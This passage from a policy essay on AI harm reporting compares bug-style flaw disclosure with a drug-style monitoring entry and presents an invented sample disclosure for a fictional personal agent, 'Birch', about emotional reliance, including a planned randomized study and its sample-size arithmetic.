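Software companies have a faster system for handling security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem (often 90 days), and then publishes. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI, with legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Balendran and colleagues also recommend learning from how programmers report and track bugs.

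Flaw reporting suits models that change every month, and it works for any fault a second person can reproduce. If a prompt makes a chatbot tell a teenager to drop her friends, an outsider can demonstrate the fault and the developer can fix it within days. But the fix would not show whether teenagers who had already received that advice were still seeing their friends. A developer could sensibly use flaw reports for bad replies and a drug-style entry for harms that develop slowly.

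### A sample disclosure entry

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that developers of medical AI write a monitoring plan before release that includes the people responsible, the alert thresholds and the conditions for withdrawing the system. An entry for a consumer product could follow the same principle.

The example entry below shows how Birch could have published the friendship survey result that it left out of its system card. Everything about Birch is invented, but the statements about OpenAI and ChatGPT are real.

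| Item | Birch's entry for emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| Product and date | Birch, an always-on personal agent. January 11, 2027 |
| Suspected harm | Users lose contact with friends and relatives because they turn to Birch for company or help |
| Category | Potential risk. Effects beyond two months are missing information |
| Evidence for | Birch remembers its users and messages them first. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that memory and the ability to complete tasks could encourage dependence. In a 2025 trial, people who used ChatGPT more socialized less, but the trial did not show which caused which |
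| Evidence against | We surveyed 200 users and found no change in their friendships after two months. We had no comparison group, and a harm to 1 user in 100 would have affected only about two of them |
| Possible benefits | Users may spend the time they save with other people. Isolated users may feel less lonely |
| Groups we are most concerned about | Adults who live alone, people who have recently lost a partner or a job, and people who use Birch for hours a day |
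| Wording in the app | "We don't know whether using Birch every day leads people to see less of their friends. We are running a study to find out. You can stop Birch from messaging you first in Settings." |
| Planned study | We will recruit 10,000 adults and randomly give half of them Birch now and half in six months. After six months we will compare the share in each group who talk to a friend or relative outside their home less than once a week |
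| Person responsible | Head of user research |
| Dates | Protocol by February 26, 2027. Last participant finishes by November 30, 2027. Results by February 29, 2028 |
| Where the results will appear | A public study register, whatever they show |
| Result that would change the product | If the share is higher among people with Birch, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, we will turn off unprompted messages for all users within 30 days. We will turn them back on only if a redesigned version passes the same test |
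| If we miss a date | We will say so on our home page within a week and accept no new users until we complete the overdue step |
| Status | Pending |

The size of the study depends on how small a harm Birch wants to detect. If 10% of people without the agent would be out of touch by this measure after six months, Birch needs about 7,700 people to finish the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It could therefore lose up to 23% of its volunteers. A rise to 12% would mean 20,000 more people out of touch for every million users.

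With that many participants, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points would trigger the change to the product. A smaller difference would not show that the product is harmless, because the study would miss a true rise of half a point, or 5,000 people per million users, about nine times in ten. In that case, Birch should keep the entry open and publish the largest effect that its results could not rule out.
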